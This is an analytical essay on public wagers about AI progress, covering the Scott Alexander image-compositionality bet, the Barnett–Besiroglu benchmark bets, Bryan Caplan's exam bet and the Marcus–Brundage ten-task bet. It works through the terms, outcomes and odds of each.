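- The raven was on the robot's head instead of its shoulder and had no key in its mouth.
- The fox had no visible lipstick, though Chen allowed that Alexander might have had a sharper copy.
- None of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

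Only the cat prompt clearly passed. In a separate comparison, 20 raters preferred Imagen's pictures on three prompts and DALL-E's on the other two, so Imagen was not clearly much better than DALL-E, which had scored zero. Surge AI concluded that the bet should stay open, but expected future models to get the prompts right soon. Alexander withdrew his claim. (Surge AI's write-up gives the stake as $3,000, but Alexander's terms set it at $100.)

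Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, thought the whole method was unsound. He objected that five prompts were a tiny sample, that the bet allowed ten tries per prompt when no school exam would, and that Alexander had tested several models and celebrated the best one. Marcus preferred Winoground, a benchmark of 1,600 items. A system must match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People scored about 90 percent, while none of the models Winoground's creators tested did much better than chance.

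Marcus was right about the ten tries. His comparison of the five prompts to five tosses of a penny was too harsh, because a model is far less likely to put a bell on a llama's tail by chance than a penny is to land heads. Winoground could not have settled this bet, because it tests matching images to captions rather than generating them. Still, a large benchmark is much better evidence about a general ability than five pictures. Alexander granted that Marcus had a point about how sure anyone should be after five examples, but maintained that the pictures were "some evidence" for scaling. He also maintained that Google had not tricked him, because he had been the one begging for access.

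Chen's team repeated the test in January 2024 to settle a forecasting question about whether any model had won by the end of 2023. The combined forecast of 85 people on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was a 90 percent chance that one would, though Alexander reports 62 percent on prediction markets. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 did better than Midjourney but passed only the cat and farmer prompts. The llama's bell was still not on its tail, the raven still had no key in its mouth, and the astronaut was not quite holding the fox in the one picture where it wore lipstick.

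Some forecasters were probably predicting the quality of the pictures, when the question was whether a model would satisfy Chen, whose raters had shown in 2022 how literally they read the prompts. One miss doesn't prove bad forecasting, though, since a 90 percent forecast should fail one time in ten. Alexander was also wrong that DALL-E 3 would solve all of these problems.

By December 2024, Google's Imagen 3 could finally draw the llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander gave the model three out of five, which would have been enough to win, but the raven picture was not stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. He could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its end.

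On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got all five right, each on the first try. The imaginary coin-tossing model would do that about once in 33,000 attempts, so GPT-4o's result was much better evidence of progress than the bet required. Gwern ruled for Alexander, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

| Model and grader | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Farmer | Passed |
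|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 (Alexander) | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Imagen, September 2022 (Surge's raters) | no | yes | split | no | no | 1 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Chen) | no | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| GPT-4o, June 2025 (Gwern) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

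Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had behaved. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander acknowledged that he had adjusted the terms to suit the models' limitations, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. His victory post had said that the two agreed to let robots stand in for people. Alexander accepted that Vitor was right and apologized.

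The bet's outcome is clear evidence against Vitor's view that the problem was as hard as human-level AI. It is weaker evidence that making models larger was enough to solve it. DALL-E 2 was a separate image program that turned random noise into a picture, while GPT-4o is a language model that produces images itself, piece by piece, much as it produces text. So GPT-4o was not the larger but otherwise unchanged DALL-E that Alexander had predicted, and it was also not the hybrid with symbolic systems that Marcus had recommended.

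### Marcus's reply and Alexander's answer

The day after Alexander's announcement, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet, but denied that it settled anything larger. Alexander had described it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus called this a motte and bailey, which means proving a modest claim and then taking credit for an ambitious one. He wrote that he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because it was stupid. He argued that developers can add training data to fix any known problem without finding a general solution, and that these five prompts had been public for three years.

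Marcus then tried new prompts on GPT-4o. One asked for five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had both arms, the bear had only two heads, and the bicycle still had a wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own pictures when it tried to identify the errors. A few weeks earlier, in *Image generation*, Marcus had tested Google's Imagen 4, which still failed to draw a horse riding an astronaut in all four attempts. OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his old examples but could not draw a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right wrist that showed 3:20.

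Alexander replied that his post had already dealt with everything except the worry about training data, and that it would be easy to show GPT-4o succeeding on other prompts of about the same difficulty. The post did include a failure, in which GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, and with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admitted that the model has access to the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

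Alexander's argument about training data is stronger than Marcus's, partly because of a test that Marcus ran. Marcus reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. He concluded that the model succeeds on prompts people have discussed and does worse on others. But the prompts it failed were also much harder than those in the bet, so their difficulty could explain the failures just as well as their novelty.

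A rough calculation shows how much a prompt's difficulty matters. Suppose a model gets each condition in a prompt right 90 percent of the time, the bet's prompts have about three conditions each, and the stage prompt has about ten. The model would then have a 21 percent chance of getting all five of the bet's prompts right on the first try, and an 18 percent chance of failing the stage prompt four times in a row. Neither result would be very surprising, and the same model could produce both.

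However, Marcus is right about the word "master". A person who can draw a bear with three heads can usually still do it when the picture also includes a donkey. Alexander's comparison with memory doesn't explain why a model would leave out a head when it has access to the whole prompt. His proposed remedy also depends on the model detecting its own mistakes, which GPT-4o did badly in Marcus's test. All these trials were informal and used only a few images each from mid-2025 models, so they are weak evidence about what image models could do by December 2026.

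The results also fit both men's theories. DALL-E 2 failed at scenes with three or four parts, and three years later GPT-4o handled those but failed at longer ones. For Alexander, this shows one ability improving gradually as pattern matching gets deeper. For Marcus, a system without the real ability would produce the same results if its developers patched one known failure after another. Testing models on a large set of new prompts that grew steadily longer would help to tell these explanations apart. Patching should leave sudden gaps where nobody had published an example, whereas with a growing ability, performance should decline more evenly as the prompts get longer.

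Marcus ended by asking Alexander whether he wanted another bet. In less than an hour, Marcus had found half a dozen failures that would be obvious to a teenager, and he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of the inherent limits of language models. A bet would have needed a more exact condition than "easy to find", perhaps six failures within an hour. Alexander did not mention the offer in his reply. He had turned down a similar one about GPT-4 in 2022, when he expected Marcus to win.

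## Bets on benchmarks and university exams, 2022 and 2023

In April 2022, two months before Alexander bet on pictures, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30 percent. Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, researchers who study trends in AI, thought this was badly overstated. They also wrote the Metaculus questions about the Turing test and Marcus's five tasks. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 against the forecast, mostly on the scores AI systems would reach on benchmarks.

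Both were timeline skeptics who did not reject deep learning, and the people who bet against them did not reject it either. The same is true of the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet in January 2023 that AI would not be able to pass his exams. Barnett had changed sides by then and bet that it would.

### Seven conditions

The offer listed seven events:

1. AI scores above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects
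2. a developer trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices
3. AI scores above 90 percent on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems for high school students, without a calculator
4. AI solves more than 80 percent of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each
5. AI earns a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
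6. a robot washes dishes and puts them away in a cabinet, with an error rate below 1 percent and in less than 120 percent of the time a person takes
7. Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these happened by the deadline. They offered two bets, one at even odds with a deadline of January 1, 2026, and one at three to one in their favour with a deadline of January 1, 2030. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, took the first at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, putting up $1,500 against $500. A third person accepted in the comments and later thought they had a bet too, but Barnett had never followed up.

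To break even on average, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 50 percent chance of winning the first bet and only a 25 percent chance of winning the second. Barnett wrote at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet but had taken it because he expected a profit on average. Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75 percent sure of winning to expect a profit.

One commenter objected that the offer did not really contradict the post, because a person who gives dangerous AI a 30 percent chance has no obvious reason to take a bet that requires a probability of 75 percent, or even 50. Barnett answered that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them far more likely than AGI. The post's author was not convinced, because an AI that was extremely good at writing software might become dangerous without learning to drive or wash dishes. This objection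 seems right about the last two conditions, though it is hard to imagine such an AI failing the mathematics tests.

Barnett was later surprised that so few people had accepted. One reader wondered whether those who declined believed in short timelines less than they claimed, but the terms were also unattractive. A winner of the 2030 bet would gain 33 percent on the money at risk over almost eight years, or less than 4 percent a year. And someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe has little use for winnings that arrive shortly before or after it.

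Caplan had already avoided the second problem in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, on whether AI would wipe out humanity by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid in advance, and Yudkowsky will owe him money if people are still alive on that date.

### How much one benchmark mattered

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose the bet only if at least two of the seven events happened by 2026, but a single event could make losing much more likely. Suppose each event had a 25 percent chance of happening, independently of the others. The chance of at least two would be about 56 percent, so at even odds the skeptics should expect to lose, even though they thought each event unlikely. If one event then became certain, only one more would be needed, and their chance of losing would rise to 82 percent. The events were not independent, however, since faster progress in AI would make most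 of them more likely. In the extreme case where all seven happened together or not at all, their initial chance of losing would be 25 percent.

When Barnett made the offer, the best published score he knew of on the MATH benchmark was 6.9 percent. That summer a Google model, Minerva, got about half the problems right. This led Barnett to lower his estimated chances of winning to about 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet, which are also the bets' break-even points.

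He had downloaded the benchmark two days earlier, and the new figures mostly reflected what he found when he looked at the problems himself. Until then he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a hard set of competition problems. Many of the problems required only plugging numbers into a known method, and he later estimated the share at about 80 percent. The 6.9 percent score had also come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. He concluded mainly that the test was easier than he had thought, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. A commenter replied that this should still shorten his timelines, because it meant existing models had been more capable than testing had shown.

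By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose. In a retrospective comment, he found mistakes in nearly every condition:

- **MMLU:** Scores were on course to exceed 90 percent within a few years. Guessing alone gives 25 percent, and he had thought it gave 20.
- **Training cost:** The computing used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months. Another three and a half years of that would multiply it by 128, enough to meet the condition easily.
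- **APPS:** Programs could pass all of the benchmark's tests without being correct.
- **The Olympiad:** He had relied on a forecaster who may have exaggerated how hard a gold medal is.
- **Driving:** Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the bar was lower than he had meant it to be.

Barnett still thought he had been right about the dishes. He also admitted that he had used 2022 dollars carelessly in the inflation adjustment for the cost condition. Some readers misunderstood the phrase "hardware that would cost $1bn" in the summary of that condition, taking it to mean the price of a supercomputer, and he had to explain that only the cost of the training run counted.

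OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and Barnett conceded two days later. GPT-4 averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, about twice GPT-3's score, but this did not formally meet even the first condition, which required more than 80 percent in each of the 57 subjects. Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had achieved that. He conceded because he thought he was very likely to lose eventually and that any win would be on a technicality. He had also complained about the prospect of years of people declaring victory early.

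Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023, and later bet on AI in a wager about mathematics. Both men paid, and one of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research and asked permission to return it if progress turned out to be slow.

OpenAI's o1 scored above 90 percent on MATH in 2024, and in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results appear to meet two of the bet's conditions before the earlier deadline. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett explained that his timelines had been too long and that he had not noticed he would lose unless progress slowed down a lot.

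### Caplan's exams

Caplan teaches at George Mason University and is well known for betting. He told The Guardian, in *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), that he had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly because he bets against dramatic claims. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already outperform most of their economics students, so Caplan gave ChatGPT his fall 2022 labor economics midterm. It scored 31 out of 100, a D.

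Caplan thought the D showed that enthusiasts were picking out the best examples. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett recalled seeing it as amazing progress, because ten years earlier computers could barely make sense of simple sentences. He challenged Caplan to a bet.

Caplan based his skepticism on the history of technology, not on anything about neural networks. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. A commenter pointed out that someone who always predicts failure will be right 95 percent of the time but will miss every technology that matters.

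By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, which gets one attempt at each. Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of the six, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an earlier one.

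Caplan therefore sets the test, marks it and has money on the result. But the right of appeal is a real safeguard, especially because Tabarrok's claim about AI had started the argument.

Barnett paid his $500 in January 2023. At 5 percent a year, that money would have earned about $170 by the deadline. Assuming a win returns his stake plus Caplan's $500, he needed roughly a 67 percent chance of winning to break even, although the stakes look even.

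### GPT-4 gets an A

Two months later a reader gave GPT-4 the same midterm, and Caplan awarded it 73 points (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). Barnett ran the exam separately and tried to imitate Caplan's strict marking. Caplan worried that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post, which included the questions and model answers. To rule this out, he gave GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before, and it got the highest mark in the class (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

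| Model | Exam | Grader | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labor economics, fall 2022 | Caplan | 31/100 | D |
| GPT-4 | Labor economics, fall 2022 | Caplan | 73/100 | A |
| GPT-4 | Labor economics, fall 2022 | Barnett | 66/100 | A |
| GPT-4 | New public policy course, 2023 | Caplan | 74/90 | A |

Caplan acknowledged that he had been wrong and said he had expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam were a coin toss between an A and a B, the AI would get at least five As out of six only 11 percent of the time, so he must have been nearly 90 percent sure of winning. After GPT-4's first A, he put his chances of winning at 10 to 15 percent, which is about what they would be if the AI had a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam.

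Caplan did not concede. He might still get lucky, and inflation was reducing the value of what he would have to pay. Barnett had already paid his stake, so waiting cost Caplan nothing. Neither man appears to have announced a settlement since. In February 2025 the bet was still open on Manifold, where traders gave Caplan a 7 percent chance of winning.

As of late 2026, a current model would almost certainly get As from Caplan unless he wrote his remaining exams to defeat it. Svrluga reported in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (2026) that the average on a take-home midterm in advanced mathematical economics at Brown University had risen to 96, from between the 60s and the 80s in earlier years. The professor blamed massive cheating with AI.

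### Whether the scores measured the right thing

Both bets used numbers, which made them easier to follow than the argument between Marcus and Hinton about radiologists. Barnett and Caplan graded different GPT-4 answers, and their totals differed by seven points, but both were well above the 60 needed for an A. Because Barnett's thresholds were numbers rather than phrases like "human-level", he could also compare each one with a trend and find out, years before the deadline, that he had set it too low.

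Caplan knew what was on his exam, which was an advantage over the benchmarks, but his marking involved opinions. He took points off GPT-4 for failing to explain that an experiment with a universal basic income would convince supporters that the policy is misguided, and readers complained that he was penalizing it for not sharing his politics. A benchmark with an answer key avoids this problem, although the key can be wrong, as with the faulty tests in APPS.

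Whether GPT-4 understood economics is less clear. It got full marks on two questions that tested recall of what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages, a basic question about supply and demand. Some readers defended that answer because the question said that wages would "definitely" rise. Even if GPT-4 had done no better on the two recall questions than its average on the other four true-or-false questions, its total would have been 63.5, still an A.

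A model other than GPT-4 also made mistakes on introductory material. An economist writing for Econlib gave an AI repeated hints on a supply-and-demand problem, but it ended up claiming that the market remained in equilibrium even though buyers wanted less and sellers offered more. This is weak evidence about the best models of the time, because it is only one conversation and the economist acknowledged that it might have been with the wrong AI.

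Harder tests have since removed much of the doubt about whether models are just repeating what they have read. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) pointed to a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with tools for searching the literature and running calculations, answered 98 percent correctly for less than $3 per problem.

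Barnett's main reservation was instead that he had always thought there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy, which no exam score could resolve. When he conceded, he gave two forecasts for AGI, depending on its definition. If it meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. If it meant radically transforming human life, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The bet had been about something close to the first definition, while the worry in the post he was answering was about something closer to the second.

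Caplan similarly told The Guardian that the economic effects of AI would be bigger and come sooner than he had thought, but that they could be ten times what he had expected and still not be huge. His later AI bets, with Barnett and with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, were about the size of the world economy.

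## The terms of the December 2024 bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage

The bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced on December 30, 2024 is about whether AI can produce work people care about, such as legal briefs, novels and scientific discoveries. Barnett and Caplan bet on test scores, which are easy to check but are weak evidence that AI can do such work. The Marcus-Brundage bet leaves far more to the judges' discretion.

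Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and had left that October to research AI policy independently. He thought very rapid progress was the default, but he wasn't sure it would be good and wanted there to be "brakes". Marcus had once built an AI company and sold it to Uber, according to R&D World. He also worried about rapid progress if work on aligning AI with human values fell behind, so the two disagreed much more about how fast AI would progress than about whether rapid progress was desirable.

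In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can do seven or fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

### The ten tasks

1. watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or invented events, and answer questions about the characters and their motives
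2. read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer similar questions about it, including some that go beyond the literal text
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who need not be an expert, without just gluing libraries together
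7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
10. formalize proofs from the mathematical literature

The AI is not allowed to read reviews of the films and novels, and it has to produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. The bettors judged that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, that two require expert ability, and that four are near the limits of what the most capable humans can do. Judging by the order of the list, the last four tasks are the hardest.

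Marcus had published versions of all ten tasks before. The novel, code and proof tasks come from the five he offered Musk in 2022. The film task was on that list and also on one from April 2024, which Marcus wrote to test Musk's prediction that AI would soon be smarter than any one human. The other six tasks come from the 2024 list. That list also had seven physical tasks, including driving off-road, cleaning unfamiliar homes and looking after an elderly or sick person. Marcus and Brundage left these out, along with cooking from the 2022 list, partly to keep hardware from deciding the bet and partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

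That choice probably helped Brundage, since forecasters thought cooking was by far the hardest of the 2022 tasks for a machine. But it also raised the share of items that required prize-level work, from three of 14 in April 2024 to three of ten in the bet.

### Feasible for a million dollars

A task counts as done if it is technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, even if nobody has built a system to do it. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. They wanted to avoid counting a task as a failure only because it had no commercial value, which is probably the case for some tasks, such as knowing when to laugh at a film.

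The bet defines feasibility much more strictly than *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, should it choose to. Such a lab could assign hundreds of people to the task, whereas the bet allows ten person-weeks of work. The bet's budget presumably covers adapting and running an existing model, because training a leading model from scratch costs far more than $1 million.

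The feasibility rule works well for the easier tasks. If a model could probably write good obituaries after some adjustment, the judges can ask someone to adjust it and can then read the results. The rule is much less useful for Nobel-calibre discoveries, because only an actual discovery would be convincing evidence that a system can make one.

The ten-week budget is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of "little or no human involvement" in tasks 7 to 9. The terms don't specify what kind of involvement is allowed. Someone could probably spend the ten weeks setting up a system before it starts writing, but probably not reading its drafts and asking for better ones.

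A reader of Marcus and Brundage made a related complaint, that the bet was open to cherry-picking because nothing requires a system to succeed repeatedly. A model that invents cases in most of its briefs will still sometimes produce one with no invented cases. The complaint has some force for the legal briefs, although the novel and code tasks do include the word "reliably". It has less force for the prizes, because Marcus's 2024 list described those as things that the most skilled humans manage "at least occasionally", so one superb screenplay might be enough. Someone would still have to find it, though, so the AI would have to be good at picking out its own best work. If one machine-written novel in a thousand was good enough for a Pulitzer, a person reading full time for ten weeks, at eight hours a novel, would get through about 50 and have roughly a 5 percent chance of coming across a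 winner.

### How separate the systems may be

Brundage would not win the bet with ten completely separate systems. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, on the grounds that no human writes an Oscar-calibre screenplay without having seen a film. But the cost of tailoring has to be reasonable, and a system designed from the ground up for a single task doesn't qualify.

This is looser than the single-system rule that Marcus added in June 2024 to his 2022 offer to Musk. One general model with different instructions and tools for each task would almost certainly be acceptable, but it is unclear whether three models from three companies, each doing three tasks, would be.

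The rule would probably exclude a specialized system like AlphaFold, which a reader suggested might be able to do the discovery task. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had just earned its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. But it was built for one problem, and its developers chose that problem and designed the method, which is a great deal of human involvement.

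### Judges with no names yet

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone they like, take months to rule, and give an opinion on how general the successful systems are. As of December 2026, neither man appears to have named any judges.

The judges would have been easier to choose in 2024, when neither Marcus nor Brundage could tell whether a lenient panel would change the result. By early 2028 both will have a good idea, and each will have a reason to hold out for judges who suit him. The terms include no procedure for resolving a deadlock. Until there is a panel, any count of completed tasks is one person's opinion, including Marcus's remark, quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten.

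Judges could disagree about whether an AI had passed even the film task, which should be among the easiest. In a comment under the announcement, a reader mentioned that viewers still argue about whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the wife near the end. One of the bettors, apparently Marcus, replied that he was not a judge but would accept an answer of "hard to say" with considerations on each side. Another reader thought the murder was obvious, because the killer checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves, and that an AI that missed this was certainly not AGI.

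The code task has a similar problem. A reader pointed out that an operating system kernel is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and that 10,000 lines of one programming language can contain hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of another. The reader could not think of a way to specify the difficulty without specifying the program. Giving judges broad discretion is probably the best available solution, but it makes the bet harder to predict, because the bettors are partly forecasting what people they haven't picked will accept.

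### Two amendments

Marcus and Brundage clarified two of the tasks after stating them. The biographies and obituaries must match the length and quality of obituaries in The New York Times. The length limit makes the task easier, since Marcus's 2024 list had not required them to be short. The quality standard makes it harder, because dull, cautious writing can avoid obvious hallucinations but would not be good enough for the Times.

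The second amendment, which is more substantial, followed concerns about the proof task that Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, discussed with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. The resulting changes suggest that the problem was how much earlier work a proof can depend on. A published proof usually relies on theorems from earlier papers, which rely on others in turn, and libraries of formalized mathematics contain only some of these. A machine that had to formalize one "arbitrary" proof might therefore first have to formalize decades of other people's work.

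Under the amended version, judges will test the AI only on proofs that cite theorems and definitions already in such libraries, or that a reader can trace back to the libraries through a limited number of additional pages. The bettors left that number to be announced. The AI gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and must formalize all of them, though the judges make the final decision.

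The bettors called this a softening, and it does remove a great deal of work. But the pass mark is still strict, because it requires a perfect score on all 20 papers. A system needs a success rate of nearly 97 percent per paper to have an even chance of passing, and about 99.5 percent to have a 90 percent chance. The amendment also doesn't cover papers that contain mistakes. If one of the proofs is wrong, a good system should report the error instead of formalizing it, and a sensible panel would either count that as a success or replace the paper.

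### What ten-to-one odds reveal

At face value, Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000, so he would break even with a 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91 percent, chance of winning. If he was 95 percent sure of winning, he could expect to gain $900, and if he was 85 percent sure, he could expect to lose $1,300.

Marcus risks $2,000 to win $20,000, so the bet was worth taking if he thought he had a better than 9 percent chance of winning. His acceptance shows only that he put Brundage's chance below 91 percent, and he would have accepted whether he put it at 85 percent or 1 percent. In a note added to the announcement, the two men wrote that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and advised readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds".

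The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning. If they were right, the odds he offered were far too generous, and he could expect to lose about $16,000. His confidence also looks extreme next to the 2024 survey of AI researchers, who expected AI to need 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper and 22 to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. The researchers were badly wrong about mathematics, though. By August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt had conceded a bet that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

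### The pledge to donate either way

Marcus and Brundage also pledged to donate their respective sums, $22,000 in total, whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still donates his $20,000, but to a charity of his own choice. Presumably the same applies to Marcus and his $2,000, so the bet decides only who picks the charities.

How much this matters depends on what Brundage would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose first that both men would have given the same amounts to their own favourite charities anyway. Winning then moves $2,000 from Marcus's charity to Brundage's, and losing moves $20,000 the other way. Let v be the value Brundage places on a dollar given to Marcus's charity, compared with a dollar given to his own. Moving a dollar gains or loses him only 1 − v, so the bet is worth taking when

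p × 2,000 × (1 − v) > (1 − p) × 20,000 × (1 − v).

The factor 1 − v cancels, so the break-even probability is still 91 percent. But the real stakes may be very small. Marcus is unlikely to choose a charity that Brundage considers worthless. If v is 0.8, Brundage is in effect risking $4,000 to win $400.

With stakes this small, publicity matters much more. If the attention was worth $1,000 to Brundage, his break-even probability would fall to (4,000 − 1,000) / 4,400, or 68 percent. With the full $20,000 at risk, the same $1,000 would have lowered it only to 86 percent. If he cared equally about both charities, he risked only his reputation as a forecaster.

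If Brundage would not otherwise have donated, the $20,000 was the price of taking part, and he pays it whether AI completes ten tasks or none. His willingness to pay would show that he thought the public exercise was worth that much, which is to his credit, but not what probability he had in mind.

The written statement that the odds reflect Brundage's "strong confidence" is better evidence of what he believed than the money is, because he put his name to it and people can hold him to it. He does not appear to have commented publicly since then on the odds or on how he expects the bet to end, so it isn't known whether he still has that confidence.

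*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. This forecast shows his views more clearly than the bet does, but it is also cautious, since he could have expected any number from zero to four.

### Turning ten tasks into one probability

A bettor can be optimistic about every task on the list and still be more likely than not to lose. Suppose that each of the first six tasks has a 90 percent chance of success, each of the last four has a 50 percent chance, and all ten are independent. The expected number of successes is 7.4, a little short of the eight that Brundage needs. There are three ways for him to reach eight:

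| Successes among the first six | Chance | Needed from the last four | Chance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53.1% | at least 2 | 68.8% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 35.4% | at least 3 | 31.3% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 9.8% | all 4 | 6.3% | 0.6% |

Together these come to about 48 percent. Someone with these beliefs who took Brundage's side at the stated stakes could expect to lose about $9,400. To reach the break-even point of 91 percent, a bettor who considered every task equally likely would need to give each one a probability of about 89 percent, including the Nobel-calibre discovery.

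As with the 2022 tasks, the outcomes would in practice be correlated. For example, a model that gets better at following a long plot will probably be better at both films and novels. In the extreme case, a single overall level of progress decides the whole bet, so the last four tasks succeed or fail together and succeed only if the first six do. Brundage would then win whenever the last four succeed, which is 50 percent of the time. Correlation therefore hardly changes the answer in this example, mainly because the expected number of successes is already close to eight.

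Whether the tasks' outcomes are linked matters more for people with stronger views. If every task had a 90 percent chance, the chance of at least eight would be 93 percent if the tasks were independent and 90 percent if all ten succeeded or failed together. The bet would be slightly good for Brundage in the first case and slightly bad in the second. If every task had a 40 percent chance, the figures would be about 1 percent and 40 percent. A skeptic who judges each task separately and then combines the probabilities as if the tasks were independent can easily become far too sure of winning.

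### Are the criteria too hard?

Many readers thought the terms favored Marcus. One wrote that the book, screenplay and discovery tasks went well beyond AGI and verged on superintelligence, since hardly any humans can do them. Another offered to join the bet on Marcus's side even if the threshold dropped to six or seven. A poster in *On Progress Toward AGI* also thought Marcus had set the bar for AGI quite high.

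This objection is stronger than it may look because Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks. Even if AI does seven of them, including all 20 proofs, it must still produce a Pulitzer-calibre pair of books, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. If the seven were certain and these three were independent and equally likely, each of the three would need about a 55 percent chance for Brundage to break even.

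By the bettors' own grading, an AI that could do everything an ordinary adult can do, and nothing more, would complete four tasks. One that could also do the two expert tasks would complete six. Many people would call either system AGI, but Brundage would lose the bet with both.

One reader was more hopeful about the books and screenplays, and suggested mixing an AI's work with prizewinning human work that the judges hadn't read and asking them which was which. That would at least replace an argument about greatness with a test. But it might be hard to find competent literary judges who hadn't read the prizewinners, and passing for a prizewinner is slightly different from deserving a prize.

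Marcus and Brundage agreed that an AI completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. They did not claim that completing fewer would be strong evidence against it, so their agreement is compatible with the objection. The tasks are demanding partly because the bet combines tasks Marcus wrote to test for AGI with prize-level ones he wrote to test a bolder claim, that AI would be smarter than any one human.

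Other readers worried that the list was too narrow. One thought the tasks reflected what AI companies wished their language models could do, and suggested that a different sign of AGI would be a system that could handle a whole new class of questions after a person explained why its answer was wrong. Another wanted AI to do all the work of an IT department for a month without human help. Only the video game task comes close to testing how a system learns something new, and none involves weeks of work at an ordinary job. A third reader expected companies to game any published test, and these tasks will have been public for three years by the deadline.

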